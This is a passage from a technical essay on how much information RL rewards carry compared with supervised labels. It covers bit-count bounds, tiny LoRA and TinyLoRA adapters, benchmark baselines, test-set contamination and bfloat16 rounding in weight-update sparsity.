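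bits. This is the binary entropy. It weights the information in a success and the information in a failure by how often each happens.

An untrained model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has $p = 1/100{,}000$. The label then provides 16.6 bits. A success would also provide 16.6 bits, but it almost never happens, and each failure provides only 0.000014 bits. The reward therefore provides 0.00018 bits on average, about 92,000 times less than the label. At $p = 0.5$, the label and the reward both provide 1 bit, which is the most a yes-or-no reward can provide on average, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows by differentiating $H(p)$. A single success can provide more than 1 bit. For example, it provides about 10 bits when the pass rate is one in a thousand.

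Patel then plots both quantities against the logarithm of the pass rate, assuming that each tenfold improvement takes about the same compute. On that scale, rewards compete with labels only in a narrow range at the right-hand end. The range looks narrow largely because of the choice of scale. On a logarithmic scale of failure rates, the stretch from 90% to 99% success would be as wide as the stretch from 99% to 99.9%, and the low pass rates would take up little space. The choice matters less for a model that pretraining has already brought to a reasonable pass rate.

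### The number of possible answers

The label contains everything in the reward, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a guess was right. Yet Patel's formulas give more bits for the reward than for the label when the pass rate is above 50%. At a pass rate of 90%, they give 0.47 bits for the reward and 0.15 for the label, so this can't be a fair comparison.

Comparing $H(p)$ with $-\log_2 p$ is a mistake because $H(p)$ averages over success and failure, while $-\log_2 p$ covers only the case in which the answer with probability $p$ is right. If we average both, the comparison depends on the number of possible answers. With two, a failure reveals the right answer, so the label and the reward provide the same information, but with many, a failure rules out only one answer, so the label provides more.

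The last column below gives the average number of bits a label provides when there are 100,000 possible answers and the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the answers it didn't try.

| Probability of the answer tried | Label, by $-\log_2 p$ | Reward, by $H(p)$ | Label, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 | 16.5 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 15.4 |
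| 50% | 1 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.25 |

The correction makes rewards look worse, but a model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 answers is an extreme case. If the model gives substantial probability to only two or three answers, the values in the last two columns are much closer.

A toy experiment in the blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* fits the entropy formula. Small networks had to memorise one value out of $N$. When trained on the value itself, they took 2 episodes regardless of $N$. With a right-or-wrong reward, they took 19 episodes for 10 values, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. Identifying one value in 100 takes 6.6 bits, which would need only seven episodes at a full bit each. Over 129 episodes, the networks gained about 0.05 bits per episode, below the formula's maximum of 0.08 for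 a random guess among 100.

The post also reports results for a reward based on the distance from the target, which can carry more than one bit. Learning took 7,004 episodes with 10 values, and with 100 or more the networks hadn't converged after 10,000. The post attributes this to partial credit for near misses. Ord similarly suspects that a model could extract only a few useful bits per rollout from a 32-bit reward, though in theory it could provide 32.

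### The bound on a policy-gradient update

Schulman's version in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines) counts bits per episode and includes a proof. It treats each episode as a message about an unknown reward function $F$, such as the answer key to a set of maths problems. The mutual information $I(X;F)$ is the number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $F$. Let $h$ be the training history, including the current weights, $S$ the score function, and $A$ the advantage.

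1. The update from one rollout is $G = S \cdot A$. Anyone who has $S$ and $A$ can calculate $G$, and a calculation can't add information about $F$. So $I(G;F \mid h) \le I(S,A;F \mid h)$. This is the data processing inequality.
2. The model writes its rollout before the checker runs. Given the history, the text depends only on the weights and on chance, so the score contains no information about the reward function and $I(S;F \mid h) = 0$.
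3. Whatever the update reveals about $F$ must therefore come through the advantage, and $I(S,A;F \mid h) = I(A;F \mid S,h)$.
4. A quantity can't reveal more than its own entropy, so $I(A;F \mid S,h) \le H(A \mid h)$. An advantage with $B$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 B$. With a 0/1 reward and a fixed baseline there are two values, and the limit is one bit.

Someone with a copy of the model and the rollout needs only the one-bit reward to reproduce every entry of the gradient. The gradient therefore provides no more than one bit of new information, even if it has billions of entries. *sft v rl* (2025) makes the same point in reply to a debate about the length of the gradient.

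Schulman uses the bound to estimate totals for whole runs. A run on 10,000 problems with 32 samples each can absorb at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes give at most 5.3 million bits, which would fit in a file of about 0.7 megabytes. In principle, someone with the original model, the prompts, the code and the random seeds could rebuild the final weights from that file. (This ignores the extra reward for formatting and small numerical differences between machines.)

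The real totals are lower, because a reward provides a full bit only at a pass rate of 50%. If the model never succeeds, the advantage is always zero and the reward provides no information.

### Comparing rollouts of one prompt

With GRPO, a single advantage can provide more than one bit, because it depends on the other rollouts in the group. In a group of eight, it has 15 possible values, so its entropy could be as high as 3.9 bits. But eight yes-or-no rewards determine all eight advantages, so the group as a whole provides at most 8 bits. Subtracting the group average loses a little information, because a group with eight successes and a group with eight failures both get advantages of zero.

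*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* gives the entropy of $N$ independent pass/fail rewards as $N \cdot H(p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of two in eight, the entropy is 0.81 bits per rollout, or 6.5 bits for a group of eight. At one in eight, it falls to 0.54 bits per rollout.

For problems with a single correct answer, *sft v rl* derives a much lower limit. Suppose $K$ rollouts end in $M$ different answers. Either one of those answers is right or none is, so there are $M+1$ possibilities, and the rollouts together provide at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits about the answer. For example, eight rollouts with four different answers provide at most 2.3 bits.

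The two figures differ because the first includes the randomness of the model's sampling. Before the next rollout, nobody knows whether it will end in 12 or 15. But if an earlier rollout ended in 12 and failed, another 12 will fail too, and its reward gives no new information about the answer key.

If every problem had a single answer, each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's groups of 16 would provide at most $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits, and the limit for the run would fall from 5.3 million bits to about 1.4 million. Schulman's figure of 320,000 bits would fall to about 50,000. Groups provide even less when the model is guessing. For example, eight different guesses among 1,000 equally likely answers provide 0.09 bits. The lower limit doesn't apply to programming tasks, where many different programs can pass the tests and each new attempt can provide more information.

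### Where the count doesn't apply

Schulman says the limit of about one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Model-based RL also trains the system to predict what it will observe, so a failed episode can teach it a lot about its environment. A designer can also score intermediate steps. *sft v rl* puts the limit at $T$ bits when each of $T$ tokens gets a yes-or-no reward. Distillation from a teacher that scores every token uses the same idea.

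The second step of the proof can also fail when a model uses tools. If a coding model runs the tests halfway through a rollout, the results enter its context and affect what it writes next. The score then contains some information about the reward function before the final reward arrives.

When SFT trains a model on its own successful rollouts, the only outside information is that the checker accepted them, because the model wrote the tokens itself. Millidge counts every token as new information when he compares this kind of SFT with RL, so he overcounts. By the calculation in *sft v rl*, an accepted rollout provides about 10 bits when one in a thousand succeeds. Finding it takes about 1,000 rollouts, so SFT gets about 0.01 bits per rollout, much the same as RL. SFT on fresh successes and RL should therefore give similar results, which is roughly what Xiong and colleagues found with RAFT++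 and GRPO.

### Are bits about the reward worth more?

The usual reply to all three arguments is that bits about success are worth more than bits about text. Patel and Ord both partly accept this. Ord contrasts the outcome of a task, which is nearly always relevant to that task, with the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Millidge bases his explanation of RL's success on the same idea. The idea is older than RL on language models. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues that data efficiency depends on which information an agent seeks and what it retains.

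In the earlier toy model, with one decisive choice and 100 choices of style, a demonstration provides 101 bits at the start of training, one of which concerns the decisive choice. A rewarded rollout provides one bit, which also concerns the decisive choice. The average bit from the reward is therefore about a hundred times as useful, but the demonstration provides just as much information about the decisive choice. Relevance can explain why so few bits are enough, but it doesn't imply that a rollout provides more information about the task than a demonstration does.

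Text provides 3 bits per token, 15,000 times the 0.0002 bits per token of rollout that the outcome reward provided in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The run would therefore receive more relevant information per token than pretraining only if fewer than one in 15,000 bits of the text concerned the task. That is plausible when the task is competition mathematics and the text is general web text, but not when the text consists of worked solutions to the same problems.

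Millidge accepts the bit count. He thinks RL works when the model is already close to the behaviour it needs, and that it couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

### A few bits can change a lot of behaviour

Schulman's bound limits how much information an update can carry about the reward function, but not how much the update can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model uses four answer formats equally often, and the checker accepts only one. Two bits are enough to identify the accepted format, and the model can then use it on every prompt.

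KL divergence measures how much training changes a model's behaviour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that among all policies that always succeed, the one closest to the base model is the base model restricted to its successful responses. Its KL divergence from the base model is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the base model's success rate, or 2 bits per response when a quarter of responses succeed. Over 10,000 prompts with one response each, the divergence adds up to 20,000 bits. Two bits about the reward can produce all of this divergence because the prompts share weights, and a small change to those weights can change the responses to all 10,000.

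A reward can change behaviour without providing any information about correctness. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, assigned rewards at random and proved that such rewards contain zero bits about which responses are correct. They used them to train checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B on synthetic grade-school arithmetic. One checkpoint, from early in the final stage before post-training, started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

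This was an unusually good case. Across the 12 checkpoints from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10. In Chaudhry's coin-flip run, accuracy fell. Random rewards still change the weights, and the result depends on the model. When Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, one gained 4.5 points on average and the other 0.6. They don't identify the mechanism, but suggest that the model may just become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out.

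In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and again rewarded at random. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Picking that run by its accuracy supplies at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of information about correctness. Five bits are enough to select one of 32 sets of weights, but not to encode a method for solving arithmetic problems, so the ability to do arithmetic comes from pretraining.

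### "Information-dense" updates

Morris and colleagues write that RL presents "more data but less information", and put the relevant information that the reward supplies during training at $k \cdot H(R)$ bits for $k$ rollouts of a prompt. This is consistent with the same paper's conclusion that RL makes "more information-dense updates" than SFT, which is about how much performance improves for each bit stored in the finished update.

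In the smallest headline run, the 13 trained parameters take up 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Training used 7,500 problems, 4 rollouts per problem and 3 passes through the data, which makes 90,000 rollouts and at most 90,000 bits of reward. The RL update can have kept at most 208 of those bits, yet it brought the model to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. "Information-dense" is a confusing name for this result, because both updates have room for the same 208 bits and the RL update uses them more effectively.

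Tan and colleagues measured how much information SFT and GRPO store when both have plenty of capacity. They used each method to train the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, then measured how much better the adapter predicted those answers than unseen ones. From this they subtracted the difference they found in adapters trained on other additions. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%, but SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and GRPO about 57. The figures are uncertain because each comes from three runs and the subtracted difference varied by tens of bits. They are still some evidence against the idea that an RL update contains more information than an SFT update.

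GRPO stored some information because the model already got most of the additions right. When a correct answer earns a reward, the update makes every digit of that answer more likely. The reward provides at most one bit of information, and the rest comes from the answer the model sampled.

The results were very different for facts the model couldn't guess. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in another training set, and the model could answer some questions only by memorising them. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. GRPO stored none by their measure, which counts only improvement beyond a uniform guess among the 100 codes. For each code that appeared 64 times in the data, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and between 0 and 10 of them were right. One rewarded match is enough to identify a two-digit code, which carries 6.6 bits. Yet even for the code with 10 matches, training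 reduced the bits the model needed to encode it by only 0.48.

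## How small a change is enough

If a reinforcement learning run provides at most a few hundred thousand bits of information about the reward, a small adapter should be able to store all of it. Researchers test this by shrinking the adapter until accuracy drops.

### Rank-1 adapters

Schulman and Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning in both SFT and RL, so using the same rate for both methods would have put one at a disadvantage.

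"LoRA Without Regret" used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open base model from Meta, on two sets of maths problems: GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs, and over a wider range of learning rates. Another experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder collection. The learning curves were almost identical at every rank tested. Accuracy on AIME problems showed the same pattern, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning led to longer reasoning with backtracking and self-checking.

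The results were different for SFT. The team made one pass through Tulu3, a set of instruction-following examples, and one through part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. High-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning throughout. Lower-rank adapters matched it at first, then kept learning but more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

The bit counts fit this pattern. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for 6 million bits, far more than the 320,000 that the MATH run could supply. Text costs about 1 bit per token to memorise, so an SFT set of more than 6 million tokens could fill the same adapter. (A model can learn something useful from a dataset without memorising it, so this overstates what SFT needs.)

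However, Thinking Machines measured RL by the accuracy of answers and SFT by the loss on every token. An adapter with a higher loss may only be worse at predicting details of wording, so the SFT curves don't show that models trained with low-rank SFT are worse at solving problems.

The placement of adapters matters as well as their number of parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even with the same number of parameters, in both SFT and RL on MATH.

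A small replication, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in SFT and RL when data were limited. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) reported short GRPO experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, in which the policy moved further from its starting point at higher ranks. A low rank may therefore help keep the policy closer to its starting point, as well as being large enough for what the policy has to learn.

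### How TinyLoRA gets down to a few parameters

Ordinary LoRA's smallest setting, rank 1, still trains millions of parameters, which is too many to show how few RL needs. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to train fewer. It works in three steps.

1. **Freeze the main directions of each matrix.** A singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix $W$ into simple parts. Each part measures the input along one direction, scales the result, and writes it along an output direction. TinyLoRA keeps the $r$ strongest parts, with input directions $V$, strengths $\Sigma$ and output directions $U$, and never trains them. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains an $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that remixes them, so that $W$ becomes $W + U\Sigma R V^\top$.
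2. **Build $R$ from random matrices.** TinyLoRA draws $u$ random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ of size $r \times r$, freezes them, and trains only the weight $v_i$ on each. The remixing matrix is then $R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$, and TinyLoRA adds it to the model in the same way as LoRA-XS does.

3. **Share the weights.** Several matrices in the model can use the same numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. If all of them do, the adapter has $u$ parameters in total, and $u$ can be 1.

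With one parameter, training adjusts a single number, which moves every adapted matrix at once, each along its own fixed random line. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in all. Using one number per matrix gives 196 parameters, and sharing each number among about 15 matrices gives 13.

The few trained numbers are useful only because of what pretraining has already put into the frozen directions they mix. Increasing the number of frozen directions, $r$, from 1 to 2 gave a modest improvement in tests on smaller models, but larger values made results worse. Morris and colleagues suggest that the extra directions make the trained numbers harder to optimise. They used $r = 2$ in their main experiments.

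### Results on maths problems

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and took the best, averaging results over three random seeds.

| Parameters trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

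A single parameter gave RL about 4 points. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. (Their introduction gives 10,000 as the number of parameters behind the 95%, so the 120 may be less exact than it looks.)

They also trained on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems and tested on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME. The table shows the average score and the share of full fine-tuning's gain that each adapter recovered.

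| Model, as labelled in the paper | Untrained | Parameters | After RL | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 16 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 252 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 13 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 196 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 196 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
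| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 392 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

A few hundred parameters can recover most of the gain, though 196 weren't enough for the Math model. With about a dozen, the model labelled 7B-Instruct recovered two thirds of the gain and the 3B model less than a third. Two of the benchmarks are very small. AIME 2024, for example, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

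Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters could be trained for many tasks by training only a handful of them, though I am more cautious.

If the threshold is 95% of the final accuracy rather than 95% of the gain in accuracy, a larger model needs a smaller update partly because it starts closer to the threshold.

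Meta's Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 parameters and barely improved with fewer than five.

### The untrained score

The 15-point gain from training 13 parameters depends on the 76% baseline. In the same paper's table of harder benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after it, a gain of only 3.6 points.

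The 88.2% seems to belong to the base model Qwen2.5-7B rather than to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Morris and colleagues took their untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied RL directly to base models. The scores that Morris and colleagues list under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct match *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s scores for Qwen2.5-7B on all six benchmarks, before and after training. The real Instruct model scores higher, according to its developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and to *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), which reports separate TinyLoRA experiments.

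| Qwen2.5-7B version | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained (Zeng and colleagues) | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 |
| Labelled Instruct, 13 parameters trained (Morris and colleagues) | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 |
| Instruct, untrained (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 91.7 | 75.4 | 41.2 |
| Instruct, untrained (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*) | 91.6 | 75.5 | not given |

(The MATH column uses a 500-problem subset, except in the last row.)

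If the 13-parameter run started from the Instruct model, training left that model's scores on GSM8K and MATH about the same. If it started from the base model, the 10-point gain on MATH is real, but the starting model was mislabelled as Instruct. The low score on Minerva Math, a set of science and maths questions, suggests that the run started from the base model, though different graders could also explain the score.

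None of this accounts for the 76%, and Morris and colleagues don't explain it. Their table gives the same score, 76.0%, for the untrained 3B model, which may be a coincidence. Their testing method is another possible cause, because the untrained model's score varies widely. In another experiment, they describe reaching 70% as an improvement of more than 10 points, which implies a start below 60%. The model's developers report 86.7% without this training, close to the 87.0% it reached after full fine-tuning.

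A model can lose that many points by putting its answer in a place the checker doesn't read, or by continuing to write after it finishes its solution. Training would then recover points for problems the model could already solve. This takes very little information, as in the earlier example of a checker that accepts one answer format out of four.

### What a tiny update changes

Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model, so that only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers. In their runs on MATH, models with larger adapters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer responses.

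Longer responses can't explain all of the improvement. Zeng and colleagues fully fine-tuned ten base models, and responses grew longer in nine of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average score still rose from 37.2 to 59.5.

Kulkarni and colleagues provide better evidence about what training changes, because they measured accuracy with both sampling and greedy decoding. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Before GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.5% of MATH problems with sampling and 64.0% with greedy decoding. Training 256 parameters with GRPO raised the sampled score by 16.9 points and the greedy score by only 3.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model more likely to pick tokens it already rated most likely. Switching to greedy decoding would give much of the same benefit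 without training.

This also makes comparing scores across papers risky. Zeng and colleagues tested their untrained models with greedy decoding and their trained ones with sampling, which understates the gain from training.

Some tiny updates do improve greedy answers. Training 64 parameters with GRPO raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K from 68.8% to 80.5%. Such a gain can come from stopping repetition. Many greedy answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended in a loop of repeated text, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that a single TinyLoRA direction could switch the loop off. Stopping the loop can raise accuracy a lot, but it hardly gives the model a new ability to reason.

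In their experiments on the real Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO with 1 to 16 parameters raised sampled GSM8K accuracy by at most 0.4 points, from 90.9%. This isn't an exact replication, because they trained on MATH instead of GSM8K, shared each parameter across the whole model, and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Still, a 15-point gain isn't possible for a model that starts at 90.9%.

They also found that a few hundred parameters do considerably worse than millions. On Qwen2.5-7B, training four parameters gained 6.9 points, 256 gained 16.9, and a LoRA adapter with 81 million gained 28.5. They set TinyLoRA's learning rate by a formula, whereas Morris and colleagues searched for the best one, which may account for part of the difference between the two groups' results.

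### Objective or data source

With 13 parameters, RL reached 91% and SFT reached 83%. This gap is the result most relevant to the signal separation argument, which predicts that SFT needs more capacity because it has to store irrelevant details. Both methods started from 76%, so a badly measured baseline can't explain the gap.

But RL both used a reward and learned from the model's own responses, while SFT used no reward and learned from the solutions supplied with the dataset.

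With so few parameters, the difference in data could matter a lot. SFT sets the 13 parameters to make the supplied solutions as probable as possible. If those solutions are worded differently from the model's own, the best settings for imitating them may be poor for getting answers right, and 13 parameters are too few to do both. SFT on the model's own fresh successes wouldn't create this conflict, because its expected update on each prompt points in the same direction as RL's. It should therefore do about as well as RL, even with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so we can't tell from their result whether the objective or the data made the difference.

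Kulkarni and colleagues separated the reward from the policy gradient by keeping the TinyLoRA adapter and replacing GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs no gradient. It tries one setting of the adapter's parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, fits a smooth curve to all the counts so far, and uses the curve to choose the next setting. Across base models from four families, Bayesian optimisation matched or slightly beat GRPO with up to four parameters, with an average lead of 0.6 to 1.4 points in sampled accuracy on GSM8K. GRPO was better with 64 or more parameters, where there are too many combinations to search.

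A count out of 256 carries at most about 8 bits, so the roughly 480 counts that a typical search used after its initial trials carry less than 4,000 bits in total. This supports the idea that a small amount of information about success is enough to set a few parameters well. But success with so few parameters is poor evidence for the gradient filter, because a method that uses no gradient does just as well.

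### Qwen's exposure to the test problems

Small updates might work so well on Qwen models because the models were already trained on the test problems. If a model has memorised an answer, a tiny change could be enough to make it produce that answer, and we couldn't infer from the size of the change how much capacity it takes to learn to reason. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples.

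According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Qwen's developers removed a training sequence if it shared at least 13 tokens with a test sequence, in the same order, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter sequence. This filter catches close copies, but it can miss reworded problems and new problems that need the same method.

Practice on similar problems is legitimate, but it also leaves less for RL to teach. Thinking Machines chose Llama for their first RL experiments for this reason. Their rank-1 result therefore doesn't depend on Qwen, though a rank-1 adapter is more than 200,000 times the size of a 13-parameter one.

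The results of tiny-adapter runs on other model families fit the exposure theory, but they can't show whether the models lacked exposure, capacity or reward. Kulkarni and colleagues found that training up to four parameters changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. These models had little to learn from, because they solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems, and in at least 90% of GRPO's groups all four rollouts got the same reward, which leaves no gradient. Zeng and colleagues, who matched the difficulty of the problems to the model, raised Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K with full fine-tuning.

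Being a Qwen model doesn't guarantee a large gain either. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained four parameters on the full MATH training set, sampled accuracy on GSM8K rose by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Does denser reward need a higher rank?

If the adapter capacity that training needs depends on how many bits the reward supplies, a reward that supplies more bits should eventually need a larger adapter. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested this with an ordinary outcome reward, a process reward for which a separate model scored every line of the reasoning, and distillation, in which a larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored every token.

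Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with each reward, using LoRA at five ranks and full fine-tuning, with three seeds per setting. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

| Reward | Rank 1 | Ranks 4 to 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 55.0% | 46.7–54.7% | 55.3% |
| Process, at its peak | 46.7% | 45.7–51.0% | 48.3% |
| Distillation | 42.7% | 40.7–45.0% | 42.0% |

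With every reward, rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning, and higher ranks brought no clear benefit. The test set had only 100 problems, which gives each score an error of about 5 points, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. The scores for the process reward are the best reached during training, because accuracy later collapsed to zero at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

Gernitis concludes that the results falsify the capacity hypothesis and that optimisation, not information, determines how large an adapter has to be. The runs were too short to show that. Each run used 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, for a total of at most 2.5 million tokens. At one bit per token, distillation would supply at most 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about a million parameters, which can store about 2 million bits at 2 bits each. Even the densest reward would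 barely have filled the smallest adapter, so under the capacity hypothesis we would also expect little or no difference between ranks.

A sharper test would need an adapter that could store the outcome rewards (at most 1,600 bits) but not the teacher's scores. At 2 bits per parameter, a TinyLoRA adapter with a few thousand parameters would be the right size.

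## Which weights change

An adapter limits in advance what training can change. Full fine-tuning can change any weight, and researchers can compare the model before and after training to see which ones changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found the sparse changes described earlier this way. In ten public models trained with RL, 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so RL wasn't just training a few layers.

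Mukherjee and colleagues think that few weights change because the training text is close to what the model would write anyway, rather than because the gradient filter lets the reward change only the weights that matter for success. SFT on a model's own correct responses left 91.2% of weights unchanged in one case. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, left about 7% unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own, and 81.4% when the model had first learned to write similar ones. A KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with them, 68.8% without).

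Many of these figures come from models that different teams trained with their own learning rates and numbers of steps. Later work found that the learning rate matters a great deal because of how computers store the weights.

### Changes too small to store

Most RL software runs the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 bits for the fraction. It has 128 values between 1 and 2, and another 128 between 2 and 4, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the number. If an update is smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, the weight usually rounds back to its old value.

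Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. This is partly because the optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however large or small its gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.000003, one step can usually change the stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. In these five models, 95% to 98% of the weights are larger than that.

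Standard training also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up instead of being lost. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 to reach the next bfloat16 value, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction.

How far a weight moves over a whole run depends on whether its updates agree in direction. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.01 that moves the same way in 300 updates travels 0.0003, far enough to change its stored value several times. If the direction of each update is random, the weight typically ends up only about 0.000017 from where it started, and its stored value will usually look unchanged. The weights that visibly change are therefore mostly small ones and ones that training pushes consistently in one direction. Consistent pushes could come from the reward, but in SFT they could equally come from a demonstrator's stylistic habits, such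 as frequent use of semicolons.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats directly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and counted how many weights changed between one version and the next:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit with a 10-bit fraction (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16, with a 7-bit fraction | 0.61% |
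| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The updates are the same in every row. In four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of bfloat16 weights did not change at each update.

Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits, although performance on the task doesn't improve. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, removed most of it by raising the learning rate. In RL, the rate can only be raised so far before training becomes unstable, which happened above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs. SFT usually runs at higher rates, so part of the gap between RL and SFT comes from the learning rate.

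Rounding also affects how to interpret another result from Mukherjee and colleagues. They retrained two models while freezing every weight that had looked unchanged the first time. The retrained models did as well as the originals or slightly better, for example 72.2% against 69.8% on a set of MATH problems. If a weight's bfloat16 value never changes, the model computes exactly as if that weight had never moved. We should therefore expect freezing such weights to give nearly the same model, whether or not RL had found the few weights that matter.

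### How to count an unchanged weight

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as changed whenever its bfloat16 value changed. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged across 12 models, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged across three.

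The choice of measure greatly affects the result for individual models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the older measure to some of the same models. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths with GRPO, they found 77% of the weights unchanged, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 54%. For its coding counterpart, DeepCoder, they found 70%, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 46%.

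They also found an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 47% unchanged, so the training method alone doesn't determine how many weights change.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding produces much of the visible sparsity but argue that something else determines where the updates occur. Their account has three stages, which they call gates.

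1. **Small policy steps.** On-policy RL adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already gives, so each update changes the policy only a little. Clipping limits the change even without a KL penalty. If one step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the length of the weight update is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, where $\mu$ measures how sensitive the policy is to the weights in its least sensitive direction.
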